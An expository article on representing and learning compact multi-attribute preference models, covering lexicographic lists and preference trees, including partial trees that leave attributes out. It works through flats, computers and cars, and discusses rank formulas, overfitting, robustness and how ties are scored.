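# Learning compact multi-attribute preference models from examples, and whether dropping irrelevant attributes makes them more robust

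## What is a multi-attribute preference model, and why must it be compact?

A multi-attribute preference model is a rule for ranking options that differ in several respects. The options might be flats, laptops, holidays, or the answers an AI system could give to a question. Given any two options, the model returns the one a particular person prefers, or a tie. Recommender systems are the familiar use, and *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) adds product configuration and medical decision making. The paper also gives the practical reason for building a model, which is that ordinary users rarely have the patience, and sometimes lack the ability, to rank options in detail or put numbers on everything they like. A program therefore has to start from a few qualitative judgements and fill in the rest.

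An attribute is a feature with a finite set of values, such as colour or price band. An outcome is an option described by one value for every attribute, and the set of all outcomes is the combinatorial domain. Suppose someone looking for a flat considers the price band (low, medium or high), the location (central or outer) and the balcony (yes or no). The domain has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 outcomes, even if some of them are not on the market.

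The notation o ≽ o′ means that the person likes o at least as much as o′. If o ≽ o′ holds and o′ ≽ o does not, the preference is strict, written o ≻ o′. If both hold, the outcomes tie. *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) also allows neither to hold, in which case the outcomes are incomparable. A total preorder rules that case out: every pair is comparable, and the order is transitive, so o ≽ o′ and o′ ≽ o″ together imply o ≽ o″. It therefore ranks outcomes in levels, with tied outcomes on the same level. A flat-hunter who cares about price and location but not about balconies has six levels of two flats each, while one who has no ties has twelve levels of one flat each.

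### The size of the problem

A person can rank twelve flats by hand, even though there are 12! = 479,001,600 possible strict rankings, but the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of attributes. With n attributes of m values each, there are mⁿ outcomes and (mⁿ)! strict rankings. In *Learning various classes of models of lexicographic orderings*, Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues give this count as the reason for wanting a compact representation. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 outcomes. In *Preference Handling in Combinatorial Domains*, Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2008) discuss a vote on ten such issues and doubt that any voter would spend hours ranking all the combinations.

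Twenty yes-or-no attributes, which is not many for a car or a job, give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible outcomes and nearly 550 billion pairs of outcomes. The number of possible strict rankings of these outcomes has more than five million digits. A program that identifies a person's ranking by asking which of two outcomes they prefer could need over 19 million answers, which would take about 225 days at one answer per second, day and night.

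A compact model replaces the list of outcomes with a short description from which the order of any pair follows. The description can be short because the model assumes that the person's preferences have a certain structure. The simplest model below can express about 2.6 × 10²⁴ different rankings of those million outcomes. That number has 25 digits, while the number of all possible rankings has more than five million, so the model excludes nearly every possible ranking. This restriction is reasonable only if real preferences tend to have the structure the model assumes.

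### The fixed list

The simplest lexicographic model is a list of attributes in order of importance, with an order on the values of each. To compare two outcomes, we find the first attribute on the list where they differ and prefer the outcome with the better value there, regardless of the attributes further down. Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, liken this to the way a dictionary orders words by their letters.

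Suppose the flat-hunter's list is price, then location, then balcony, and they prefer a low price to a medium one, a medium price to a high one, a central location to an outer one, and a balcony to none. Flat A has a medium price, a central location and no balcony. Flat B has a medium price, an outer location and a balcony. Their prices are tied, so A wins on location, and B's balcony is not considered. Flat C has a low price, an outer location and no balcony. It beats A on price alone. It would also beat a flat D with a medium price, a central location and a balcony, even though D is better on both of the other attributes.

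*On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* (Schmitt and Martignon, 2006) states the rule formally for yes-or-no attributes. Each outcome is a string of zeros and ones, with the attributes in order of importance, and diff(a, b) is the first position at which strings a and b differ. The string with the 1 at that position wins, and if no position differs, the result is a tie. Comparing the strings as binary numbers gives the same result.

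Kohli and Jedidi tested whether people choose this way by fitting lexicographic rules to consumers' preferences among personal computers. Two-thirds of the consumers used some rule of this kind, but only one in five used the standard one. The others needed variants. One buyer ranked Dell and Compaq equally, both above an unbranded machine. Another put Dell first, then looked at price, and only then preferred Compaq to the unbranded maker, so brand mattered at two different levels of importance. The strict fixed list is therefore a starting point and doesn't describe the typical buyer. Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, in *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations*, let the list branch into a tree, where the next attribute can depend on the values above it. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (2019) uses trees whose paths may skip attributes.

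### Weighted sums and CP-nets

The best-known alternative is additive utility, which gives every value a number, multiplies it by the attribute's weight, and adds up the results. Here, the price bands score 2, 1 and 0 from low to high, and each of the other two attributes scores 1 for its better value and 0 for its worse. The four flats then rank as follows under two sets of weights.

| Flat | Price | Location | Balcony | Weights 4, 2, 1 | Weights 5, 4, 2 |
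|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | low | outer | no | 8 | 10 |
| D | medium | central | yes | 7 | 11 |
| A | medium | central | no | 6 | 9 |
| B | medium | outer | yes | 5 | 7 |

The first set of weights reproduces the fixed list. Under the second, a good location and a balcony together make up for a higher price, and D overtakes C. Kohli and Jedidi proved that a weighted sum gives a lexicographic order if and only if the smallest step on each attribute is worth more than the largest possible gain on all the less important attributes combined. With yes-or-no attributes, weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on satisfy this condition. For finite attributes, the fixed list is therefore a special case of additive utility that permits no trade-offs, and it requires only an order of importance rather than numerical weights. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025) describes a family of hierarchical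 models between the two, in which several attributes can share one level of importance and an operator combines their values. The lexicographic model is the case with a single attribute per level.

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, assumes less. Boutilier and colleagues build it from statements that hold "all else being equal". For example, a diner prefers meat to fish as the main course. The diner prefers fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish, and white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. Each statement compares only dinners that are alike in everything else, so the network leaves some pairs unranked. It does not rank a dinner of vegetable soup, meat and white wine against one of vegetable soup, fish and red wine. The first has the better main course but the less preferred soup for meat and the less preferred wine for that soup, while the second has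 only the worse main course. A lexicographic rule with the main course at the top picks the meat dinner.

Whether that is a strength depends on whether the diner would agree. The lexicographic rule ranks outcomes even where the person may never have given any evidence of a preference, while the CP-net leaves them unranked. But leaving them unranked makes comparisons harder to compute. Fargier and Mengin point out that a lexicographic tree only has to be followed down from the top until an attribute separates the two outcomes, while for CP-nets the comparison is NP-hard (no fast method for all cases is likely) even within a narrow class of networks without cycles. Finding the single best outcome is easy in both.

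### Learning from examples

Few people can state their own list of priorities, so a learning program has to recover it from examples. Each example is an observed comparison in which the person preferred one outcome to another. The program searches for a model that orders these training comparisons correctly. The model's fit is the share it orders correctly, and a model that orders all of them correctly is consistent with the examples.

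The goal of learning is generalisation, which means accuracy on new comparisons from the same source, rather than fit, which is easy to measure. Schmitt and Martignon define "the same source" by assuming that pairs are drawn at random from some unknown distribution. The learner should, with high probability, find a list that does nearly as well on that distribution as the best possible list. To estimate accuracy on new comparisons, researchers hold back part of the data. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes the usual split into training data, from which the program builds models; validation data, for choosing settings such as maximum model size; and test data, which the program does not use while learning.

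A model overfits when it fits the examples it learned from but predicts new cases poorly. An example adapted from Schmitt and Martignon shows how easily this happens. The task is to judge which of two German cities is larger. This is not a preference, but the rule is the same. Three yes-or-no attributes record whether a city has a soccer team in the national league, whether it is a state capital, and whether its licence plate code is a single letter. Hamburg has the first two, Düsseldorf the last two, and Essen only the last. Hamburg has the largest population, followed by Essen and then Düsseldorf.

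A list with the soccer team on top correctly ranks Hamburg above both other cities, but it ties Essen and Düsseldorf, which both lack a team. If the program may choose the direction of each attribute, it can break the tie correctly by adding a second entry that ranks state capitals, such as Düsseldorf, as *smaller*. The longer list is then consistent with all three comparisons, but its second entry is misleading because it counts being a state capital against Munich, the third-largest city in Germany. The one-attribute list fits the examples less well and leaves every pair of cities without a team tied, but it contains no false rule.

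The order of the list matters as much as its length. If the licence plate comes first, the model wrongly ranks Düsseldorf and Essen as larger than Hamburg, because it stops before reaching the correct entry for soccer teams further down.

### Robustness and the case for using fewer attributes

Generalisation assumes that the source of the cases stays the same, whereas robustness concerns what happens when something changes. Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which may vary. The definition also requires a range of changes to the modifier and a tolerance for how far the target may move. For a learned preference model, the target is accuracy on comparisons. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 87% when the stock of flats changes, the model is robust to that change at a tolerance of five percentage points, but not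 at a tolerance of two.

There is a mathematical limit to how robust a preference model can be. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) shows that if small steps link all the inputs, and the output never changes from one step to the next, then the output is the same for every input. Flats are linked in this way, since one can turn any flat into any other by changing one attribute at a time. A model that ranks some flats above others must therefore change its output at some step.

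Four changes matter most for learned preference models:

- *Sampling variation.* The program learns from a different handful of comparisons by the same person, and may arrive at a different list.
- *Wrong labels.* Some examples record the wrong winner, because the person slipped or was undecided.
- *Shifted cases.* The model meets options unlike those in training. Freiesleben and Grote cite a system for diagnosing eye disease that matched specialists in development but could not grade many of the images taken under poor lighting in Thai clinics.
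- *Optimisation.* Someone, or some program, searches for options that the model ranks highly. Loan applicants do this when they make small transactions only to raise a credit score.

The argument for leaving out attributes is that a model with fewer of them has fewer ways to be wrong on new cases. An attribute irrelevant to the true preference can only add errors, as the state-capital entry did. A model without that attribute cannot make those errors, whatever sample it learns from and however the new cases differ from that sample.

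The same argument appears in work on reward models, which learn from people's comparisons of AI answers and then provide the score used to train an AI system. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) analyses an idealised case in which every attribute of an answer is either causal or spurious. The true reward depends only on the causal attributes and on products of two of them, while the learned reward may use all attributes and all such products. With five causal and fifteen spurious attributes, the learned reward has 210 coefficients. Of these, 195 should be zero, but chance patterns in the training comparisons can make any of them nonzero.

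The analysis assumes that the spurious attributes are known, but a learner starts without this information. *BiasReducer* (2026) notes that the answer a person prefers may be both longer and more confident than the one they rejected. The person may have chosen it for its length, its confidence, or both, and a program that drops the wrong attribute removes the person's actual reason from the model.

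## How does a lexicographic preference tree rank outcomes?

A fixed list applies the same priorities to every outcome, but in a lexicographic preference tree, or LP-tree, the priorities can depend on the values of the more important attributes. Booth and colleagues give the example of a computer shopper who prefers any laptop to any desktop. Among laptops, colour matters next, and she prefers yellow because she doesn't want to bring the usual black machine to meetings. Among desktops, the optical drive matters more than the colour, and she prefers black to yellow. In both cases she prefers a drive that writes DVDs to one that only reads them. A fixed list can't represent her preferences because both the order of importance and the preferred colour change with the type of computer.

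### The parts of a tree

Booth and colleagues define the tree for binary attributes, which have two values each, and note that the definition extends to attributes with more values. Every node has one attribute and a conditional preference table that gives the local preference, which is the order on that attribute's values. Every attribute appears exactly once on every path from the root to a leaf. A node above the leaves can have two outgoing edges, one for each value, in which case the rest of the tree can differ between the two values. Otherwise it has a single edge, and all outcomes go on to the same next node.

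The shopper's tree has five nodes:

```
type: laptop > desktop
 ├─ laptop  → colour: yellow > black  → drive: writer > reader
 └─ desktop → drive: writer > reader  → colour: black > yellow
```

Each table here has a single row because the split at the root already separates laptops from desktops. If the root had only one outgoing edge, the colour table could still distinguish them with two rows, one ranking yellow before black for laptops and the other ranking black before yellow for desktops.

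A table may depend only on attributes higher up the path. Suppose colour came above the drive, but the shopper preferred yellow for computers with a writer and black for computers with a reader. A yellow computer with a writer and a black one with a reader would differ first in colour, but a different colour preference would apply to each, so the tree could not compare them.

### From the tree to a ranking

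To compare two outcomes, we start at the root and follow the path for as long as they have the same values. The first node at which their values differ is the deciding node, and the outcome with the better value there wins. Take a yellow desktop with a writer and a black desktop with a reader. They have the same type, so the comparison moves along the desktop branch to the drive. The writer wins there, even though the shopper prefers black desktops. Comparing all the outcomes in this way gives the full ranking:

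| Rank | Type | Colour | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laptop | yellow | writer |
| 2 | laptop | yellow | reader |
| 3 | laptop | black | writer |
| 4 | laptop | black | reader |
| 5 | desktop | black | writer |
| 6 | desktop | yellow | writer |
| 7 | desktop | black | reader |
| 8 | desktop | yellow | reader |

*Learning Conditional Lexicographic Preference Trees* (Bräuning and Hüllermeier, 2016) describes the same process as gradually breaking ties. At first, all eight computers are tied. The root puts the four laptops above the four desktops, the second level splits each group into two pairs, and the third level splits the pairs. Two different computers could remain tied only if some path omitted an attribute or some table ranked two values equally.

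The result is a linear order, which means a strict ranking with no ties and no cycles. Any two different outcomes have exactly one deciding node, because they differ in at least one attribute and every attribute is on the path. One of them therefore wins. To rule out cycles, suppose that o beats o′ and o′ beats o″. Both deciding nodes lie on the path that o′ takes through the tree, which leaves three cases:

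- If the node that separates o from o′ is the higher one, then o″ still has the same value as o′ there, so o beats o″ at that node.
- If the node that separates o′ from o″ is the higher one, then o still has the same value as o′ there, so again o beats o″.
- If it is the same node, the local preference puts the value of o above that of o′, and the value of o′ above that of o″. The local preference is itself an order, so o beats o″.

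Fargier and Mengin's definition also allows ties in the tables and missing attributes, but they prove that a tree gives a linear order only if it has neither. The buyer in the previous section who ranked Dell and Compaq equally would need a table with a tie.

### Conditional and unconditional trees

Trees fall into four classes, depending on what can vary between branches. Importance is unconditional (UI) if the attributes come in the same order on every path, and otherwise conditional (CI). Local preferences are unconditional (UP) if each attribute's values are ranked the same way throughout the tree, and otherwise conditional (CP). Booth and colleagues draw one small tree for each class. All four have the type of computer at the root, with laptops first, and rank writers above readers.

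| Class | Laptops | Desktops | Possible rankings with three binary attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIUP | colour (yellow first), then drive | colour (yellow first), then drive | 48 |
| UICP | colour (yellow first), then drive | colour (black first), then drive | 768 |
| CIUP | drive, then colour (black first) | colour (black first), then drive | 96 |
| CICP | colour (yellow first), then drive | drive, then colour (black first) | 1,536 |

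The UIUP tree is a fixed list, and the CICP tree is the shopper's own. Both rank the yellow desktop with a writer above the black desktop with a reader, the UIUP tree because of colour and the CICP tree because of the drive. The UICP and CIUP trees rank the black desktop higher because of its colour.

The last column follows Booth and colleagues' method of counting trees. Three attributes have 3! = 6 orders of importance and 2³ = 8 combinations of preferred values, so there are 6 × 8 = 48 fixed lists. If importance is conditional, there are three choices for the root and two for the next node on each branch, so the 6 becomes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. If preferences are conditional, the 8 becomes 2⁷ = 128, because a fully branched tree has seven nodes and each can have its own preferred value. Conditional preferences add far more rankings than conditional importance does. Even the CICP class covers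 fewer than 4% of the 8! = 40,320 strict rankings of eight outcomes.

Liu and Truszczynski (2016), in *Learning Partial Lexicographic Preference Trees and Forests over Multi-Valued Attributes*, call a tree collapsible if all its paths follow one common order of attributes. A collapsible tree with branches can be replaced by a smaller, equivalent tree with a single path, where any differences between the branches' local preferences become rows in the tables. If there are no differences, every table has one row and the result is a fixed list. The shopper's tree is not collapsible because colour comes before the drive on one path and after it on the other.

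Collapsing matters because an LP-tree is not always compact. With 20 binary attributes, a fully branched tree has 1,048,575 nodes, one fewer than the number of outcomes. A fixed list has 20 nodes with one row each. A UICP tree also has 20 nodes after collapsing, but the last attribute's table has 524,288 rows if that attribute depends on all the others. Liu and Truszczynski therefore single out trees in which each table depends on at most k attributes, for some small k. With k = 1, the 20 tables have at most 39 rows in total.

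The tables along a UICP tree's path form a CP-net of the kind described in the previous section, as Lang, Mengin and Xia point out in *Aggregating Conditionally Lexicographic Preferences on Multi-Issue Domains*. The tree also ranks the attributes by importance. The diner's preferences become a UICP tree once we rank main course first, soup second and wine third.

The names of the classes vary from paper to paper. Booth and colleagues' CP-UI is called UI-CP by Lang and colleagues and UICP by Liu and Truszczynski. The number of classes varies too. Booth and colleagues have six, including a class FP for local preferences that are fixed and known before learning starts. Lang and colleagues, who study voting, use "fixed" for whatever all voters share and apply it to importance as well, which gives nine classes. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* has only three, with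 every tree that does not collapse counted as CICP.

The word "linear" can also be confusing because its definition varies. Booth and colleagues call any tree with a single path linear, even if its tables are conditional. *Learning Lexicographic Preference Trees from Positive Examples* (Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin, 2018) uses the term only for the fixed list.

### An outcome's rank

A short formula gives the position of any outcome without listing the others. For a fixed list over n binary attributes, number the levels from 1 at the top to n at the bottom. Then

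rank(o) = 2ⁿ − Σ 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs over the levels i at which o has the preferred value. The best outcome has rank 1 and the worst has rank 2ⁿ.

This works because the rank of o is 1 plus the number of outcomes that beat it. If o has the worse value at level i, the outcomes that beat it there have the same values above level i, the better value at level i, and any values below. There are 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ such outcomes, since n − i attributes lie below level i. Adding these numbers over all the levels where o has the worse value gives the total that beat it. The numbers for all n levels add up to 2ⁿ − 1, so subtracting the numbers for the levels where o has the preferred value from 2ⁿ gives the same rank.

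In the UIUP tree above, a yellow desktop with a writer has the worse value at level 1 and the preferred value at levels 2 and 3. Its rank is 8 − (2 + 1) = 5, directly below the four laptops.

Lang and colleagues derived the sum in this formula as an outcome's Borda score, a voting measure that gives an outcome one point for every outcome ranked below it. They showed that the sum gives this score for every LP-tree, provided that the levels are counted along the outcome's own path. In the shopper's tree, the yellow desktop with a writer has its drive at level 2 and its colour at level 3. Only the drive has the preferred value, so the rank is 8 − 2 = 6, as in the table of eight computers.

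The calculation also works in reverse. For the computer with rank 3, 8 minus 3 is 5, which is 101 in binary. The digits give the preferred value at the root, the worse value at the second level and the preferred value at the third, so the computer is a black laptop with a writer. With 20 attributes there are over a million outcomes, but the same method finds the one at any given rank in 20 steps.

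*The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) gives a general version for attributes with more than two values. Each node on the outcome's path contributes the number of values better than the outcome's own, multiplied by the number of value combinations for the attributes further down. The rank is 1 plus the sum of these products. Flat A from the previous section has a medium price, a central location and no balcony. One price band is better, and location and balcony have four combinations, so price contributes 4. No location is better, so location contributes 0. Having a balcony is better, and no attributes are further down, so balcony contributes 1. Flat A therefore ranks 1 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 6 out of 12.

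### Weights that halve

The sum in the rank formula is an additive utility. The attribute at level i has weight 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ, which is added to an outcome's utility if the outcome has the preferred value at that level. With three attributes, the weights are 4, 2 and 1. With 20, they start at 524,288 and halve at each level down to 1.

Each weight is one more than the sum of the weights below it, as in 4 = (2 + 1) + 1. An advantage at one level therefore outweighs any number of advantages at lower levels, as a lexicographic order requires. With the weights 4, 2 and 1 from the previous section, each flat's score is the number of flats ranked below it.

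This works for fixed lists but not for trees whose importance or preferences are truly conditional. In the CIUP tree, the drive matters more than colour for laptops but less for desktops, so a weighted sum would have to give the drive the larger weight for laptops and the smaller one for desktops, which no single set of weights can do. The UICP tree has a similar problem, because yellow would have to score higher than black for laptops and lower for desktops.

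The halving weights are also proportional to the number of pairs each level decides. The eight computers form 28 pairs, of which the root decides 16, the second level 8 and the third level 4. In a list of 20 binary attributes, the top five levels decide about 97% of all pairs of outcomes, and the other fifteen decide the remaining 3%. Real comparisons are rarely spread evenly over all pairs, though. If price is at the top of the list and someone looks only at laptops in one price band, price no longer distinguishes them, so the lower levels decide much more.

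### Groups of attributes at one node

Many rankings do not fit any tree with one attribute per node. If the attributes are binary, the top half of a tree's ranking contains exactly the outcomes that have the preferred value of the root attribute. So if the outcomes in the top half of a ranking have no attribute value in common, no attribute can be the root.

Fargier and Mengin give an example with two attributes, which we can picture as the colours of a jacket and trousers. Someone likes all black best, then all white, then a black jacket with white trousers, and finally a white jacket with black trousers. The two best outfits differ in both jacket and trousers. A tree with the jacket at the root can rank matching trousers higher, but it must rank both outfits with a black jacket above the all-white one. Of the 24 strict rankings of four outfits, 8 cannot be represented by a lexicographic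 tree because their top two outfits differ in both attributes.

Bräuning and Hüllermeier solve this problem by allowing a node to hold a group of attributes. The node's table orders all combinations of their values, as if the group were one attribute with many values. For the outfits, a single node with both attributes lists the four combinations in the right order. Fargier and colleagues (2018) call a tree with at most k attributes at each node a k-LP-tree.

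A tree can mix nodes for single attributes with nodes for groups of attributes. In an example from the 2022 paper by Fargier and colleagues, a traveller can leave now or next month, go to one of three cities, and travel by plane or by car. The traveller prefers any trip now to any trip next month. For trips now, one node ranks the six combinations of city and transport. For trips next month, the tree ranks first by transport, with car preferred to plane, and then by city, with city 3 first, then city 1, then city 2.

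The rank formula still applies. A flight to city 1 next month ranks below all six trips that leave now, the three car trips next month, and the flight to city 3 next month, so its rank is 1 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 11 out of 12.

A single node with all the attributes can represent any ranking, but its table lists every outcome, so the model is no longer compact. Bräuning and Hüllermeier therefore limit the number of attributes per node, and used a limit of two in their experiments. Fargier and Mengin proved that every increase in the limit makes new rankings possible. With three binary attributes, trees with one attribute per node can represent 1,536 of the 40,320 strict rankings. A limit of two raises this to 3,840, and a limit of three allows all of them.

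Another example by Fargier and Mengin is a ranking that needs all three attributes in one node. With each outcome written as three binary digits, the ranking from best to worst is 111, 101, 100, 000, 110, 010, 001, 011. No position has the same digit in all of the top four outcomes, so no single attribute can be the root, and no pair of attributes can be either. Fargier and Mengin built this ranking entirely from statements that each compare two values of one attribute, so simple judgements don't guarantee that a small tree can represent the whole ranking.

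Larger groups also give a learning program more freedom to fit chance patterns. The value combinations at a node can be ordered in 24 ways with two binary attributes, 40,320 ways with three, and about 21 trillion ways with four. The 2022 paper reports promising results on real data with groups of fewer than four attributes, but notes that larger groups greatly increase the model's size and may lead to overfitting.

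Some groups are unnecessary. Suppose a node for jacket and trousers ranks both outfits with a black jacket above both with a white one. We can then replace it with a jacket node and put a trousers node below it without changing the ranking. The 2018 paper calls such nodes decomposable and shows how to recognise them. Of the 24 possible orders for a pair of binary attributes, 16 are decomposable and the other 8 need a group.

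## What changes when a tree leaves attributes out?

A complete LP-tree tests every attribute on every path, so even a flat-hunter with no view on balconies gets a model that prefers one value to the other. Liu and Truszczynski (2015), in *Learning Partial Lexicographic Preference Trees over Combinatorial Domains*, dropped this requirement. Their partial lexicographic preference tree, or PLP-tree, can leave attributes out of some paths or out of the whole tree, and it treats outcomes that it does not separate as equally good. The original version was for binary attributes. In 2016 Liu and Truszczynski extended it to attributes with any finite number of values, using this definition:

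- Every node above the leaves has one attribute and a strict order on all of that attribute's values.
- Every such node has one outgoing edge for each value.
- The leaves have no attribute.
- Each attribute appears at most once on any path.

The definition differs from that of a complete tree only in its last condition. Comparisons work as before, except that two different outcomes can now reach the same leaf without meeting a deciding node, and then they tie. If we draw each node's edges from the best value on the left to the worst on the right, the leaves from left to right are the levels of the ranking. A PLP-tree therefore always gives a total preorder. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* uses nearly the same definition but calls the result a lexicographic preference tree, so an "LP-tree" in that paper may be partial.

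### Thirty-six cars in seven classes

Liu and Truszczynski illustrate the definition with cars that have three body types, two makes, three price levels and two transmissions, which makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 outcomes. One buyer's tree has four nodes:

```
body type: minivan > sedan > sport
 ├─ minivan → make: Honda > Ford
 ├─ sedan   → price: medium > low > high
 └─ sport   → transmission: manual > automatic
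```

It sorts the 36 cars into seven tied classes:

| Positions | Cars | Attributes left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Honda minivans | price, transmission |
| 7–12 | Ford minivans | price, transmission |
| 13–16 | medium-priced sedans | make, transmission |
| 17–20 | low-priced sedans | make, transmission |
| 21–24 | high-priced sedans | make, transmission |
| 25–30 | manual sport cars | make, price |
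| 31–36 | automatic sport cars | make, price |

The size of a class is the product of the number of values each omitted attribute can take. The path to the Honda minivans omits price, which has three levels, and transmission, which has two types, so six cars share that leaf.

In this tree, only price matters among sedans, so a medium-priced Ford sedan with an automatic transmission beats a high-priced Honda sedan with a manual one. The tree leaves out price for minivans, so a cheap Honda minivan ties with an expensive one. Few real buyers would accept that tie, and the tree is correct only for those who don't care what a minivan costs.

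The 36 cars form 630 pairs. Body type decides 432 of them, the three lower nodes decide 120, and 78 (12%) remain tied. The share of tied pairs shrinks quickly as paths get longer. With binary attributes, a tree whose paths all have length k leaves about one pair in 2ᵏ tied. If there are 20 attributes and every path tests five, each leaf holds 32,768 outcomes, but only 3% of all pairs are tied. Even with few ties overall, a tree can be useless for some choices. For example, the car tree gives no help to someone who has already decided on a Honda minivan.

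Paths can also have different lengths. In another of Liu and Truszczynski's trees, the buyer prefers sport cars to sedans and sedans to minivans. The tree then ranks sport cars by transmission and make, ranks minivans only by make, and leaves all twelve sedans tied. It never tests price.

### Ties and incomparable outcomes

In the earlier of their two papers, Booth and colleagues also allow trees to omit attributes, but they call the undecided outcomes incomparable rather than tied. A tie means that the person likes both outcomes equally, while incomparable outcomes may or may not be equally liked. If a tree's only gaps are paths that end early, this is a difference of interpretation. The undecided outcomes all compare the same way with every other outcome, so we can give them the same rank, as Booth and colleagues suggest. This produces the same total preorder as a PLP-tree.

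A path in a learned tree can end because the person is indifferent to the remaining attributes or because the program ran out of examples on that path. In the second case, a tie between two alternatives isn't enough evidence that the person likes them equally.

Real ties can be very common. Liu and Truszczynski built their test data from collections of items that already had class labels, and counted items with the same label as equally good. One collection has 1,728 cars with four grades of acceptability. Of its 1,492,128 pairs, 809,407 (54%) are ties. A complete tree with strict local preferences would break all of them. Liu and Truszczynski's definition of learning includes ties as "equivalence examples", which a tree satisfies if both outcomes reach the same leaf, but their algorithms learn only from strict examples.

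Researchers also disagree about how to score a tie when the person preferred one outcome. Bräuning and Hüllermeier use three measures. Correctness is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of pairs the tree decides. Completeness is the share of pairs it decides. The C-index gives half a point for a tie. In *Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models* (2008), Yaman, Walsh and colleagues more leniently call a model consistent with an observed choice if it ranks the chosen object above the other or ties them. They reason that an indifferent expert still has to pick something, so a recorded choice may hide a tie.

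Suppose a tree gets 15 of 20 strict comparisons right and 2 wrong, and leaves 3 tied:

| Measure | Effect of a tie | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Liu and Truszczynski) | counts as a failure | 15/20 = 75% |
| Correctness (Bräuning and Hüllermeier) | no effect | 13/17 = 0.76, on a scale from −1 to 1 |
| Completeness (Bräuning and Hüllermeier) | lowers the score | 17/20 = 85% |
| C-index (Bräuning and Hüllermeier) | counts as half right | 16.5/20 = 82.5% |
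| Share consistent (Yaman and colleagues) | counts as consistent | 18/20 = 90% |

The choice of measure has the largest effect on very short models. An empty tree, which ties everything, has an accuracy of 0%, a C-index of 50% and a consistent share of 100%. Anyone comparing short and long trees therefore has to state how they treat ties.

### Four measures of compactness

A model can be compact in at least four ways. It can use few attributes in total, few attributes per path, few nodes, or few entries in its preference tables, where an entry is one row that orders an attribute's values. Liu and Truszczynski measure size by the number of entries, which equals the number of nodes only if every table has a single row.

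Each model in the next table improves on the one above it in exactly one of these measures:

| Model | Attributes in total | Attributes per path | Nodes | Entries | Levels in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of all four attributes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| The car tree | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| The car tree with make at all three lower nodes: Honda first for minivans and sedans, Ford first for sport cars | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
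| The same ranking as a collapsed tree | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Fixed list of body type and make | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The car tree halves the number of attributes per path but has as many nodes and entries as a fixed list of all four attributes. A seller who uses the tree must still record every attribute. The explanation of any single comparison is shorter, though, because it never involves more than two attributes.

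Even the number of attributes per path depends on how we draw the tree. The car tree is collapsible because no path contains two of the three lower attributes, so no two paths can order them differently. The collapsed version is a single path with four nodes, for body type, make, price and transmission. The table for make has a row only for minivans, the table for price only for sedans, and the table for transmission only for sport cars. A missing row means that all the values tie. The ranking is the same as before, and for any given car, only two attributes have a row that applies, so it makes sense to count only those two.

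The tree that never tests price shows that one tree can also be smaller than another by some measures and larger by others. It uses three attributes, one fewer than the car tree, but it has five entries instead of four, and its longest path has three attributes instead of two. Both trees divide the cars into seven classes and have an average path length of two over the 36 cars.

The gap between the measures becomes much larger with more attributes. For the collection of 1,728 cars, which has six attributes, a fixed list needs at most 6 entries, a collapsed tree in which each table depends on at most one other attribute needs at most 21, and a branching tree can need 853, according to Liu and Truszczynski. The longest path has six attributes in every case. The size of a full tree also depends on the order of the attributes. It has 853 nodes if the three attributes with four values come first,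 but 580 if the three with three values do.

### Criteria and conditions

An attribute in a tree is a criterion if it decides which of two outcomes is better, and a condition if its value changes which attribute matters next or which values are better further down. Body type in the car tree is both, while make is only a criterion. In a PLP-tree every value has its own edge, so an attribute is a criterion but not a condition when the subtrees below its edges are identical.

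Every attribute that serves as a condition in a PLP-tree is also a criterion, because splitting the tree on an attribute always means ranking its values. If two outcomes reach a node and differ on its attribute, that node decides between them. Its order is strict and covers all the values, so one outcome must be preferred.

This causes problems when an attribute matters only as context. For example, a traveller might prefer the coast to the mountains in summer and the mountains to the coast in winter, but have no preference between the seasons. The summer coast and the winter mountains then tie for first place, and the summer mountains and the winter coast tie for last.

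No PLP-tree gives this ranking. With season at the root and summer first, the tree gets three of the four strict preferences right. It reverses the fourth by ranking the summer mountains above the winter mountains, and it breaks both ties. A tree that leaves season out and always prefers the coast does worse. It gets one strict preference right, reverses one and ties the other two.

The error is harmless as long as nobody compares holidays across seasons. If the traveller's employer sets the dates, every choice is between two summer holidays or two winter holidays, and the tree with season at the root gets them all right. Such choices don't determine which season should come first, so a program learning from them has to pick an order arbitrarily. That order matters once someone uses the model to choose from a year-round catalogue.

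### Ties inside a node

A natural remedy is to let a node rank some values equally. Booth and colleagues note that the pre-ordered search trees in Wilson's *An efficient upper approximation for conditional preference* (2006) allow this. Wilson's *Efficient Inference for Expressive Comparative Preference Languages* generalises these trees so that a node can hold several attributes.

These trees can also be partial. In Wilson's example, a traveller chooses between Paris and London, spring and summer, and one week and two. The root ranks Paris above London, and the only other node ranks one week above two for holidays in Paris. All four London holidays tie, and season does not appear in the tree.

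However, ties within a node do not allow season to serve purely as context. Suppose the root tied summer and winter, and a node below it ranked the summer coast above the summer mountains. Both summer holidays would tie with the winter coast, since the root decides those pairs. By transitivity, the two summer holidays would also tie with each other, which contradicts the lower node.

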